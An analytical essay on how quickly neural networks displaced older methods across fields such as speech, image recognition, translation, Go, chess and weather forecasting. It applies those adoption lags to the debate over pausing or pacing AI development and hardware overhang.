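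How easily a neural network fit into existing systems seems to have mattered at the start. Vanhoucke notes that a speech engineer could plug any program that estimates the probability of a state into the existing recogniser. This made networks easy to try, and speech had its first competitive result before any of the other fields. Google also started with parts of products. According to *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), Google Brain had worked on speech and image recognition before it first set out to rebuild an entire consumer product, Translate.

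Replacing only part of a system also leaves more work for later. Speech groups removed the Gaussian mixtures quickly but kept the hidden Markov model for years, and Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search. Google moved 97 languages to neural translation within 11 months of the first launch, partly because one network replaced what Schuster calls "lots of individual pieces", which engineers had tuned more or less separately.

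Simpler methods also brought in new people. The best speech recognisers of the late 2000s transcribed each recording, adapted to the speaker, and then repeated both steps. Vanhoucke calls their complexity a huge barrier to entry. By 2013, a free toolkit called Kaldi gave any laboratory a strong recogniser to start from. ImageNet also attracted newcomers, with 13 of the 16 teams that used neural networks in 2013 new to the classification task.

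### Contests, free software and training time

Public contests provide the clearest dates, but there is little sign that they sped up the switch to deep learning. Speech researchers had shared test recordings but no annual contest, and they took only about three months longer to switch than researchers in the other fields, a difference well within the uncertainty of the majority date. Products depended on contests even less, since Baidu launched its neural translation service two years before WMT first tested Chinese translation.

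Free software helped the teams that followed the pioneers. The 2013 ImageNet teams built on Toronto's code, and hobbyists copied AlphaGo Zero from a published description. TensorFlow, now Google's best-known tool for building neural networks, came too late to explain the early cases. Google released it on 9 November 2015 (Dean and Vinyals, 2015, *Large Scale Distributed Systems for Training Neural Networks*), when nearly every ImageNet team already used neural networks. Google's translation team had been using it since that September. It was also slower than its rivals in early tests. One training step of AlexNet took 326 milliseconds in TensorFlow and 96 in Torch, an older free toolkit, largely because TensorFlow still relied on an older version of Nvidia's software library.

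A field's speed may depend more on how long its experiments take than on which tools they use. Dean and Vinyals sort experiments by running time. If a result takes minutes or hours, researchers can work interactively, and they tolerate a wait of one to four days. If it takes one to four weeks, they attempt only the most valuable experiments and progress stalls. For anything over a month, Dean and Vinyals advise "Don't even try".

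| Experiment | Time to train | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first speech network, if run on an ordinary processor | About a year | Not worth trying |
| Microsoft's Switchboard network, 2011 | About 20 days | Only for valuable experiments |
| Oxford's ImageNet networks, 2014 | Two to three weeks | Only for valuable experiments |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Five to six days | Slightly beyond tolerable |
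| Edinburgh's Go network, 2014 | Four days | Tolerable |

On one machine, a team can run about 18 experiments a year if each takes 20 days, or about 90 if each takes four. Graphics chips sped up Google's first speech experiments, which nobody would have begun without them. Adding machines shortens training further. In Google's tests, training 50 copies of an image network together instead of 10 cut a run from 80.3 hours to 19.6, making it about four times faster with five times the hardware.

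New results also spread quickly. According to High Scalability, Dean said that in the old cycle a paper took about a year to pass through a conference, while in machine learning, groups around the world download a new paper and publish extensions to it within a week. This helps explain why most researchers switched in only about a year, and why the switch took about the same time in each field.

### The cost of running a network

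A method can beat its rivals in laboratory tests and still be too slow or expensive to serve to millions of people. In most of these fields, engineers solved this problem within months. They made speech networks about eight times faster on an ordinary processor, and Google's translation system fifty times faster. By June 2013 Google had fitted its speech network into four megabytes, and a complete dictation program of about 40 megabytes ran in real time on a 2011 phone.

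Image networks became smaller even as they became more accurate. Dean and Vinyals list AlexNet with 60 million weights and 16.4% error, and GoogLeNet, two years later, with five million weights and 6.7% error. At one byte per weight, GoogLeNet takes up about five megabytes, small enough for a phone app.

Another way to save computation is to run the large network only when needed. Gmail's Smart Reply, which Google announced in November 2015, suggests short answers to emails. A small network first estimates whether a message is likely to get a short reply, and a large recurrent network writes suggestions only if it is.

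Chess is the exception because a program that takes longer to evaluate each position examines fewer of them and plays worse, whereas a slow translation can still be good. Stockfish's developers therefore could not simply add a large network and pay for more computers. They had to wait for the small, fast networks developed for shogi.

### People who changed fields

The same few people worked on deep learning in several of these fields. Ilya Sutskever worked on AlexNet, Google's 2014 translation network and the 2014 paper about predicting Go moves. Vanhoucke led Google's research on speech quality, had joined a deep learning infrastructure team by June 2013, and helped develop GoogLeNet in 2014. Schuster co-wrote a 1997 paper on recurrent networks that read a sequence in both directions, and nearly twenty years later helped build the Google translation system whose first layer works this way.

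Companies paid heavily for such people. Parloff describes a race to hire them after the 2012 ImageNet contest, with Google hiring Hinton and two students, Facebook hiring Yann LeCun, and Baidu hiring Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain. The work in speech recognition had begun more modestly, when Li Deng invited Hinton to visit Microsoft in the summer of 2009. Three student internships followed.

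It is less certain whether hiring sped up the products. Edge credits Google with dramatic improvements in image recognition six months after it bought Hinton's company, but Google's photo search team had started copying AlexNet before its inventors joined the company. Hiring also had limits in translation, where Google had no neural product until 2016 despite employing Sutskever from 2013. Experienced people could quickly apply a working method to a new field, but finding one still took years.

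### Regulators and the strength of the old method

Diabetic eye screening is the only entry in the table where a regulator had to approve the product. The first device was authorised 16 months after Google's decisive study, which was longer than speech or photo search took but shorter than the 20 months Stockfish took without a regulator.

The size of the network's lead over the old method better predicts how fast each field switched. On the Switchboard speech benchmark, the network cut the error by a third. In slides from 2011, Microsoft called this "unusual" and said few technologies had ever achieved as much. AlexNet cut the best conventional error by 37% when both used only the contest's images. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In these three fields, leading groups or companies were using networks in public products or in serious competition within a year. In chess,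 AlphaZero led Stockfish by only about 50 Elo points in 2018, and programs with and without networks then competed on equal terms for almost two years.

A strong old method also makes a new one look worse at first than it is. Hinton and colleagues wrote in 2012 that Gaussian mixtures were so successful that any new method would struggle to beat them. The hybrid recognisers of the early 1990s had lost to them for this reason. Researchers had spent decades on the mixtures and very little time on the alternative, so the comparison reflected that effort as well as the merits of the two ideas.

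### Counts across many fields

Broader counts can show whether the same thing happened outside these four or six cases. The most striking come from Google. Clark (2015), in the Bloomberg article *Why 2015 Was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the company went from sporadic use of deep learning in 2012 to thousands of projects in 2015. Parloff, citing a Google spokesperson, gives two projects in 2012 and more than 1,000 in September 2016, which is about nine doublings in four years, or roughly one every five months.

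The two articles disagree, since thousands in 2015 cannot have become just over a thousand a year later. The discrepancy probably comes from the unit being counted. The charts that Google's engineers showed in their talks count directories of code that contain a file describing a network. One team can create many directories for variations on an experiment, and a directory may never lead to a product. Google's use of deep learning certainly grew very fast, but these numbers don't show what share of its products had switched.

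IBM's Watson system won a televised quiz in 2011 without deep learning. By 2016, according to IBM's chief technology officer, deep learning had improved almost all of Watson's 30 component services.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change*, examined about 130,000 computer science papers from a large public archive of preprints. A program grouped words that tend to occur together into 28 topics, two of which concerned deep learning. Deep learning papers made up 3% of the total before 2012 and 15% afterwards, and their share rose in nearly every branch of computer science. The increase was about the same among the most cited papers of each year, so a surge in weak papers did not cause it.

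The method probably counts too many papers. For each topic j, the program adds up the weights T of the topic's words that appear in a paper's abstract, and assigns the paper to the topic if

Sⱼ ≥ ½ · Tⱼ,max

where Tⱼ,max is the weight of the topic's most characteristic word. Suppose the strongest word has a weight of 1.0 and "deep learning" has 0.6. One mention of "deep learning" is then enough, even in a paper that only compares its own method with a network. On the other hand, 15% is an average over several years in which the share was climbing, so the share at the end of the period was higher.

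Even so, 15% is far from a majority. Klinger and colleagues found deep learning papers concentrated in a few subjects, mainly computer vision, machine learning, artificial intelligence and neural networks. Most other subjects had begun to use the method without switching to it. This suggests that deep learning took over a handful of fields while spreading thinly across many others.

Language research moved nearly as fast as vision. Young, Hazarika and colleagues (2017), in *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, chart a rising share of deep learning among the long papers at four leading language conferences over six years. They trace the rise partly to word embeddings, which represent each word by a list of a few hundred numbers. In a simple version, a network learns to predict a word w from a neighbouring word c:

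p(w | c) = exp(u_w · v_c) / Σₖ exp(u_k · v_c)

Here v_c is the list for the neighbouring word, u_w is a second list for the word to be predicted, and the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar lists, so a program that has learned something about "house" can apply part of it to "cottage". The training needs only unlabelled text.

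Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published a fast way of learning these lists in 2013. Anyone could download finished lists and use them as input to an existing program, so word embeddings had the same role in language research as the hybrid recogniser had in speech. Downloading them also spared each team from training on billions of words. Young and colleagues note that words such as "good" and "bad" appear in such similar sentences that their lists can be almost identical, which is a serious problem for a program that has to tell praise from complaint.

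### The fields that fell late or not at all

Speech, images, translation and Go are famous because deep learning came to dominate them, so averaging their lags underestimates the typical lag. Fields where networks kept losing have the longest lags, but the average leaves them out because they have no decisive result. One remedy is to include these fields and count their lags as longer than any that has ended.

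| Field | Decisive neural result | Years after AlexNet's win |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | August 2011 | −1 |
| Image classification | October 2012 | 0 |
| Go | January 2016 | 3 |
| Translation | August 2016 | 4 |
| Diabetic eye screening | End of 2016 | 4 |
| Chess | December 2018 | 6 |
| Weather forecasting | November 2023 | 11 |
| Tables of mixed data | January 2025, for small tables | 12 |
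| Poker | None; a program without a network won first | – |

The median replacement time is about a year and a half for the four famous fields and four years for all nine. The nine are still not a fair sample, because they were chosen partly for their interest, and including industrial uses that nobody wrote about would probably raise the median.

Tables of mixed data are the most important late case, because so much of the world's business data takes this form. A bank's table of loan applicants might have columns for income, postcode, age and number of late payments. The leading method for such data is gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees. Each new tree h learns to predict the errors that remain:

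F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν · h_m(x)

Suppose the program first predicts that every house costs 300,000 dollars, and one house costs 400,000. The first tree might learn that this prediction underestimates large houses by 80,000 on average. With ν at 0.1, the prediction for that house rises to 308,000, and the next tree works on the remaining 92,000. Hundreds of these steps produce an accurate model in minutes on an ordinary computer.

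Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data*, compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly with about 10,000 rows, and tried many settings for each method. The trees predicted better and were also faster. They lost much of their advantage when the researchers smoothed out abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, because trees handle sudden thresholds well, while networks tend to fit gradual curves. Useless columns harmed simple networks more than trees. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the data, so that each new column was a blend of the old ones, the networks beat the trees. A column such as income has a meaning of its own, whereas a single pixel in a photograph means little, and trees exploit this by splitting on one column at a time.

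In work on tabular data, a bank's analysts had the same access to networks, graphics chips and free software as anyone else. Deep learning still did worse than rival methods for a decade after AlexNet, until a new way of training changed that. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a network called TabPFN on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, the network uses the rows with known answers to predict the missing ones, without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods did after four hours of tuning.

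Deep learning took longer to catch up on larger tables. *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark, found that boosted trees were still strong contenders, that other networks had caught up when given enough time for tuning, and that models like TabPFN were best on small datasets. In November 2025 a successor, TabPFN-2.5, which Grinsztajn helped to build, extended the method to tables of 50,000 rows and beat tuned trees to lead that benchmark. The first competitive result in this field is hard to date because networks had won on individual datasets for years, and nobody has counted how many companies have switched.

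Deep learning came late to weather forecasting for a different reason. The existing numerical models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics forward in time on a supercomputer, had improved steadily for decades. A network also needs many examples of past weather on a complete grid, but real measurements are patchy. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had filled the gaps by running a physical model over old observations, which gave an hourly record of the whole atmosphere back to 1979 and earlier.

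Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which was trained on this record, matched or beat the European centre's main forecast on standard measures in November 2022. A year later, *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* reported that Google DeepMind's GraphCast network was more accurate than the European forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single TPU.

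The European centre put its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, into operation on 25 February 2025, 15 months after GraphCast's publication in *Science*. The centre reported that the network outperformed the physical model by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The centre kept running the physical model because it has a finer grid and predicts more quantities. The network also starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that the physical model helps produce.

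## What the lags show about a released overhang

Neural networks took more than 13 years to spread through the fields described so far, from speech in 2011 to small tables of data in 2025. That history is relevant to the current debate over whether governments should pause AI development. Opponents of a pause warn that chips would keep improving during it and that companies would use all the improvement at once when it ended. The revival of neural networks looks like a precedent because it also began with inputs that few people were using.

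### The case against a pause

The argument from history has four steps:

1. Chips, data and training methods accumulated while neural networks were out of favour.
2. A few demonstrations, above all AlexNet's, showed how to combine them.
3. Neural networks then overtook rival methods in one field after another.
4. A pause would let inputs accumulate again, so ending it would bring a similar burst.

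The best-known proponents go straight to the last step and argue from hardware. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than people. In the passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he favours reaching AGI soon, partly because progress from AGI to more powerful systems would then probably be slower, "due to less of a compute overhang". He also writes that AI developers will probably need to slow down together at critical junctures, so his worry about overhang is an argument against delay now that leaves room for delay later.

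In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose estimates the hardware overhang that a pause in AI development could create. Belrose argues that a realistic pause would restrict software but not chip research, because graphics chips have many other uses. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, chips would be 16 times better value after a ten-year pause, and companies could use the whole gain on the day it ended. Lifting the pause gradually would shrink this jump but not remove it. Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of a catastrophe comes from sudden jumps, because researchers correct an AI system's faults by trial and error and a jump leaves them too little time.

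Grace (2022) argues in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* that people who fear a dangerous machine should at least consider preventing anyone from building it, instead of only trying to build a safer one first. Heninger, of the research group AI Impacts, took the overhang objection seriously and looked for precedents in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. Heninger imagines a worldwide five-year ban on AI progress that then ends completely, and concedes that if catch-up growth were certain to follow, it might be better not to pause, since safety researchers would have less time to study the newest systems.

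Heninger therefore examined technologies that depend on one important input, as vehicles do on engines and large structures do on steel, and found no clear case of overhang. Discussion of the post turned up two partial cases, land speed records and perhaps the US navy between the world wars. A reader's comment on the AI Impacts blog gives a good reason why AI might still be an exception. Progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a ban, but progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains large models.

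### How much a pause would store

The size of the stock depends on whether companies keep buying chips during a pause. Belrose's figure covers only better chips, so it applies to a company that spends the same amount after the pause as before. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a paused company's computing power keeps doubling every six months. That is plausible for a short pause, because customers would still pay to use the existing models.

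| Length of pause | Better chips only, doubling every 2.5 years | Chip purchases continue, doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times as much computing power | 4 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 16 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | About 1,000 times |

The last figure is an upper limit, since chip makers would struggle to supply a thousandfold increase in five years. The middle column is less alarming than Belrose's essay suggests. A 16-fold gain is four doublings, and the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. A ten-year pause with flat budgets would therefore build up about two years of growth at that pace.

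Gan also works out how quickly a lab would catch up. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every 12 months if nothing else changes. Suppose a lab at full speed would reach some milestone in month t₀. If it pauses for d months starting in month z, it reaches the milestone in month tₚ, where

2^(tₚ/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + 2^(z/12) · (2^(d/12) − 1)

Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a lab needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. With a 12-month pause at the start, the right-hand side is 2.83 + 1, or 3.83, and tₚ is 23.2 months. The lab recovers nearly seven of the 12 months it lost, because it needs only about 11 months after the pause instead of 18. Progress after the pause is much faster, as Belrose fears, but no milestone arrives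 earlier than it would have without the pause.

Whether faster progress is more dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. Gan separates the risk of operating a powerful model, which grows with each month of use, from the risk of training a stronger one, which grows with each step in capability. A lab that catches up quickly spends less time at each dangerous level. The scenario starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. An early 12-month pause lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing during it. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the lab operates a more dangerous model during the pause.

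These results assume that a given step in capability is equally risky whether a lab takes it quickly or slowly. Belrose denies this, and Gan acknowledges that catch-up after a pause could add risk if rushing a step makes it more dangerous. Nobody has measured how the danger changes with speed. Deep learning's takeovers in the 2010s don't provide evidence on this, because a faulty translation engine posed no comparable danger. The 75% figure is also a judgement by the AI Futures Project.

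Stored computing power also lets a country that breaks a joint pause catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a rival that is six months behind. A rival that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it resumed 24 months into the pause, it would take 5.7 months, because its chips would have multiplied. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause.

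The result also depends on who holds the chips. At the start of Gan's pause, a rival with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China in computing power at nine to one, so most of any stored computing power would be in American data centres unless China built faster during the pause.

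### What the takeovers released

Speech recognition fits the idea of an overhang, because the same ingredients could have produced its decisive result perhaps three years sooner. Image recognition fits less well, because the ImageNet collection was only three years old when AlexNet won.

Translation and Go do not fit the overhang explanation. In 2012 nobody had invented attention or AlphaGo's value network, and no amount of spare computing power could have replaced them, so they were not part of any stock of unused inputs. Gwern would answer that the methods were missing only because few people were paid to look for them. That may well be true, but a shortage of researchers is not an overhang, and a pause on AI research would make the shortage worse.

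Chess is an odd case. Nasu's small network needed no special hardware, so a programmer could probably have built something like it years before 2018.

If one shared overhang had powered all the takeovers, they should have come close together. The decisive results in image recognition and translation were 46 months apart, and weather forecasting took another seven years. Training budgets also grew over this period. If the computing power behind leading systems doubled every six months, it rose about 200-fold in those 46 months. Improvements in computing power per dollar, at Belrose's rate, account for a factor of about three, and the remaining factor of about 70 came mostly from companies using more chips for longer.

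The 2012 result therefore seems to have released unspent money more than unused hardware. Companies could already buy hundreds of graphics cards, and they did so once they had reason to think it would pay. A wide definition of overhang could include this money, but the same reserve would not be available after a pause, because AI companies already spend heavily on computing power, whereas in 2012 the record-setting network ran on two cards made for video games.

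### Neglect and prohibition

Neural networks recovered from neglect, and a pause would be a prohibition. The two differ in ways that push in opposite directions.

In speech, images, translation and Go, most researchers took 13 to 16 months to change methods after the decisive result, partly because they had spent years on the alternatives. After a pause, nobody would need convincing, and AI companies would already have working methods, trained staff and plans for the next model, so they could start at once. This makes a burst more likely than the history suggests.

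The supply of chips is evidence against this. Before 2012, video game players paid for the graphics chips that researchers later used, so the stock grew regardless of interest in neural networks. AI companies now buy their own chips, so a pause that hurt their income would also slow the growth of the stock. The effect would be small in a short pause but large in one long enough for customers to tire of the same models.

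Belrose also doubts that a realistic pause would stop research. Researchers who cared least about safety would join laboratories in countries without a pause, some of them remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad, and legal ones would exploit loopholes in the definition of a leading model. If so, methods would keep improving along with hardware, which would make the burst larger. But a leaky pause would also build up a smaller overhang, since people would already be using part of it.

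### What is different now

Each takeover of the 2010s required a team to build a network for one task. A large language model can attempt to translate text, write code or summarize a legal contract on the day it is released, and anyone with an account can try it. In many kinds of office work, the wait for a first usable version has almost disappeared.

Changing an existing product still takes time, and Google Translate allows a direct comparison, because the same service has now gone through two replacements.

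| Step | Neural translation | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| First competitive result at WMT | September 2015 | 2023 |
| Decisive result at WMT | August 2016 | 2024 |
| Google Translate starts using it for ordinary text | September 2016 | December 2025 |
| Next stage | 97 languages by August 2017 | Android users in Japan in September 2026 |

The second replacement went more slowly at every stage, although Google had the models, the chips and the users. The older neural system was already good, so users had less to gain, and larger models cost more to run. Chips that serve paying customers also can't be used for other work. In 2012 graphics cards were easy to buy because few scientists wanted them, but a lab training a much larger model today would have to take chips from services that earn money.

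Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions set the pace of change in much of the economy. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They do not treat such obstacles as fixed, and want to study whether computer simulation could shorten the trials. They see other obstacles as less justified, such as resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, or bans on legal advice from AI.

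Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made a stronger claim in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI trails its invention by decades. The slow start of automated eye screening supports their claim so far.

The takeovers are also a poor guide to slower kinds of work, because in each of them teams could tell within hours whether a change had helped, using measures such as word error rate, top-5 error or the result of a Go game. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks like these and on open-ended ones, where people disagree about what a good answer is. A hospital has to wait months or years to learn whether a program improves its patients' health.

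These obstacles slow the spread of AI through society, but they do much less to slow an AI lab that uses its own models for research, which is where Altman and Belrose fear a burst. No outside regulator oversees a lab's internal tools unless a new law creates one, the lab's staff know the technology better than anyone, and much of their work can be scored. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about hospitals and law firms while Belrose is right about the labs.

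### Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days

By late 2026 the debate had moved from pauses to *pacing*, or controlling how fast the most capable systems improve. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls a pause a blunder if AI progress later resumes in a worse position, and presents pacing as a way to flatten the curve of progress. Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and proposes limiting how fast AI can improve AI.

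The limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a lab could not use a new, significantly more capable model to improve later models. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version voluntarily.

Such a wait would build up very little overhang, because the lab's researchers would keep its chips busy while working with the previous model. Only the new model's advantage over the old one would go unused, for a couple of months. The delays would still add up, because every generation of models would have to wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that 60-day waits would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and 14-day waits by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone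 full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

Lifland estimates that if a lab delayed the main training run of a new model by six weeks but continued its other research, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. Lifland suspects the actual delay would be slightly longer, but the estimate still illustrates how easily a lab could make up for a pause that covers only part of its work.

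Limits on computing power would leave a larger overhang. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving chips from capabilities research to customers and safety research. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement of AI by AI, by about a year. But the chips would still exist, and lifting the cap would release them. If a lab had used half of its computing power for capabilities research before the cap, as in Gan's scenario, its research computing power would more than triple overnight and its research speed would rise by about 80%. Larsen and Dean consider a year too short, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

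Some critics find the proposed waits far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Overhang is a weak objection to a 60-day wait but a more serious one to Lifland's plan. If the negotiations failed, both countries could resume research with several years of accumulated chips.

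### A fast and a slow estimate

If companies came out of a pause with a much better model, how long would that model take to reach half of the places where it was useful?

The fast estimate is one year, assuming the model works without being rebuilt for each task, people reach it through services they already use, no outside body has to approve it, and it beats the old method by a wide margin. Most entrants to the ImageNet and WMT contests switched within 13 months under roughly these conditions, and Google moved 97 languages to neural translation in 11 months. General models could shorten the year, but Google's second replacement suggests they would not always do so.

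**The slow estimate is ten years.** It assumes that each use needs approval, new equipment or a way to pay for it, and that organisations have to change how they work. Ten years may be too short, because eye screening had reached far less than half of its market eight to eleven years after AlexNet.

Most economies contain both kinds of use. If f is the share of uses that spread at the fast rate, the share reached after t years is roughly

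f · (1 − 2^(−t)) + (1 − f) · (1 − 2^(−t/10))

| Share of uses that spread quickly | Reached after 2 years | Reached after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 44% | 63% |
| One fifth | 25% | 43% |

Nobody knows the value of f, and the answer depends on it more than on the exact length of either estimate. If most work resembles translation, the effects of a burst would reach much of the economy before governments could write rules for it. If most work resembles eye screening, governments would have years to respond to the effects on jobs and services, but far less time to respond to changes inside the AI labs, where conditions are closest to those of the fast estimate.
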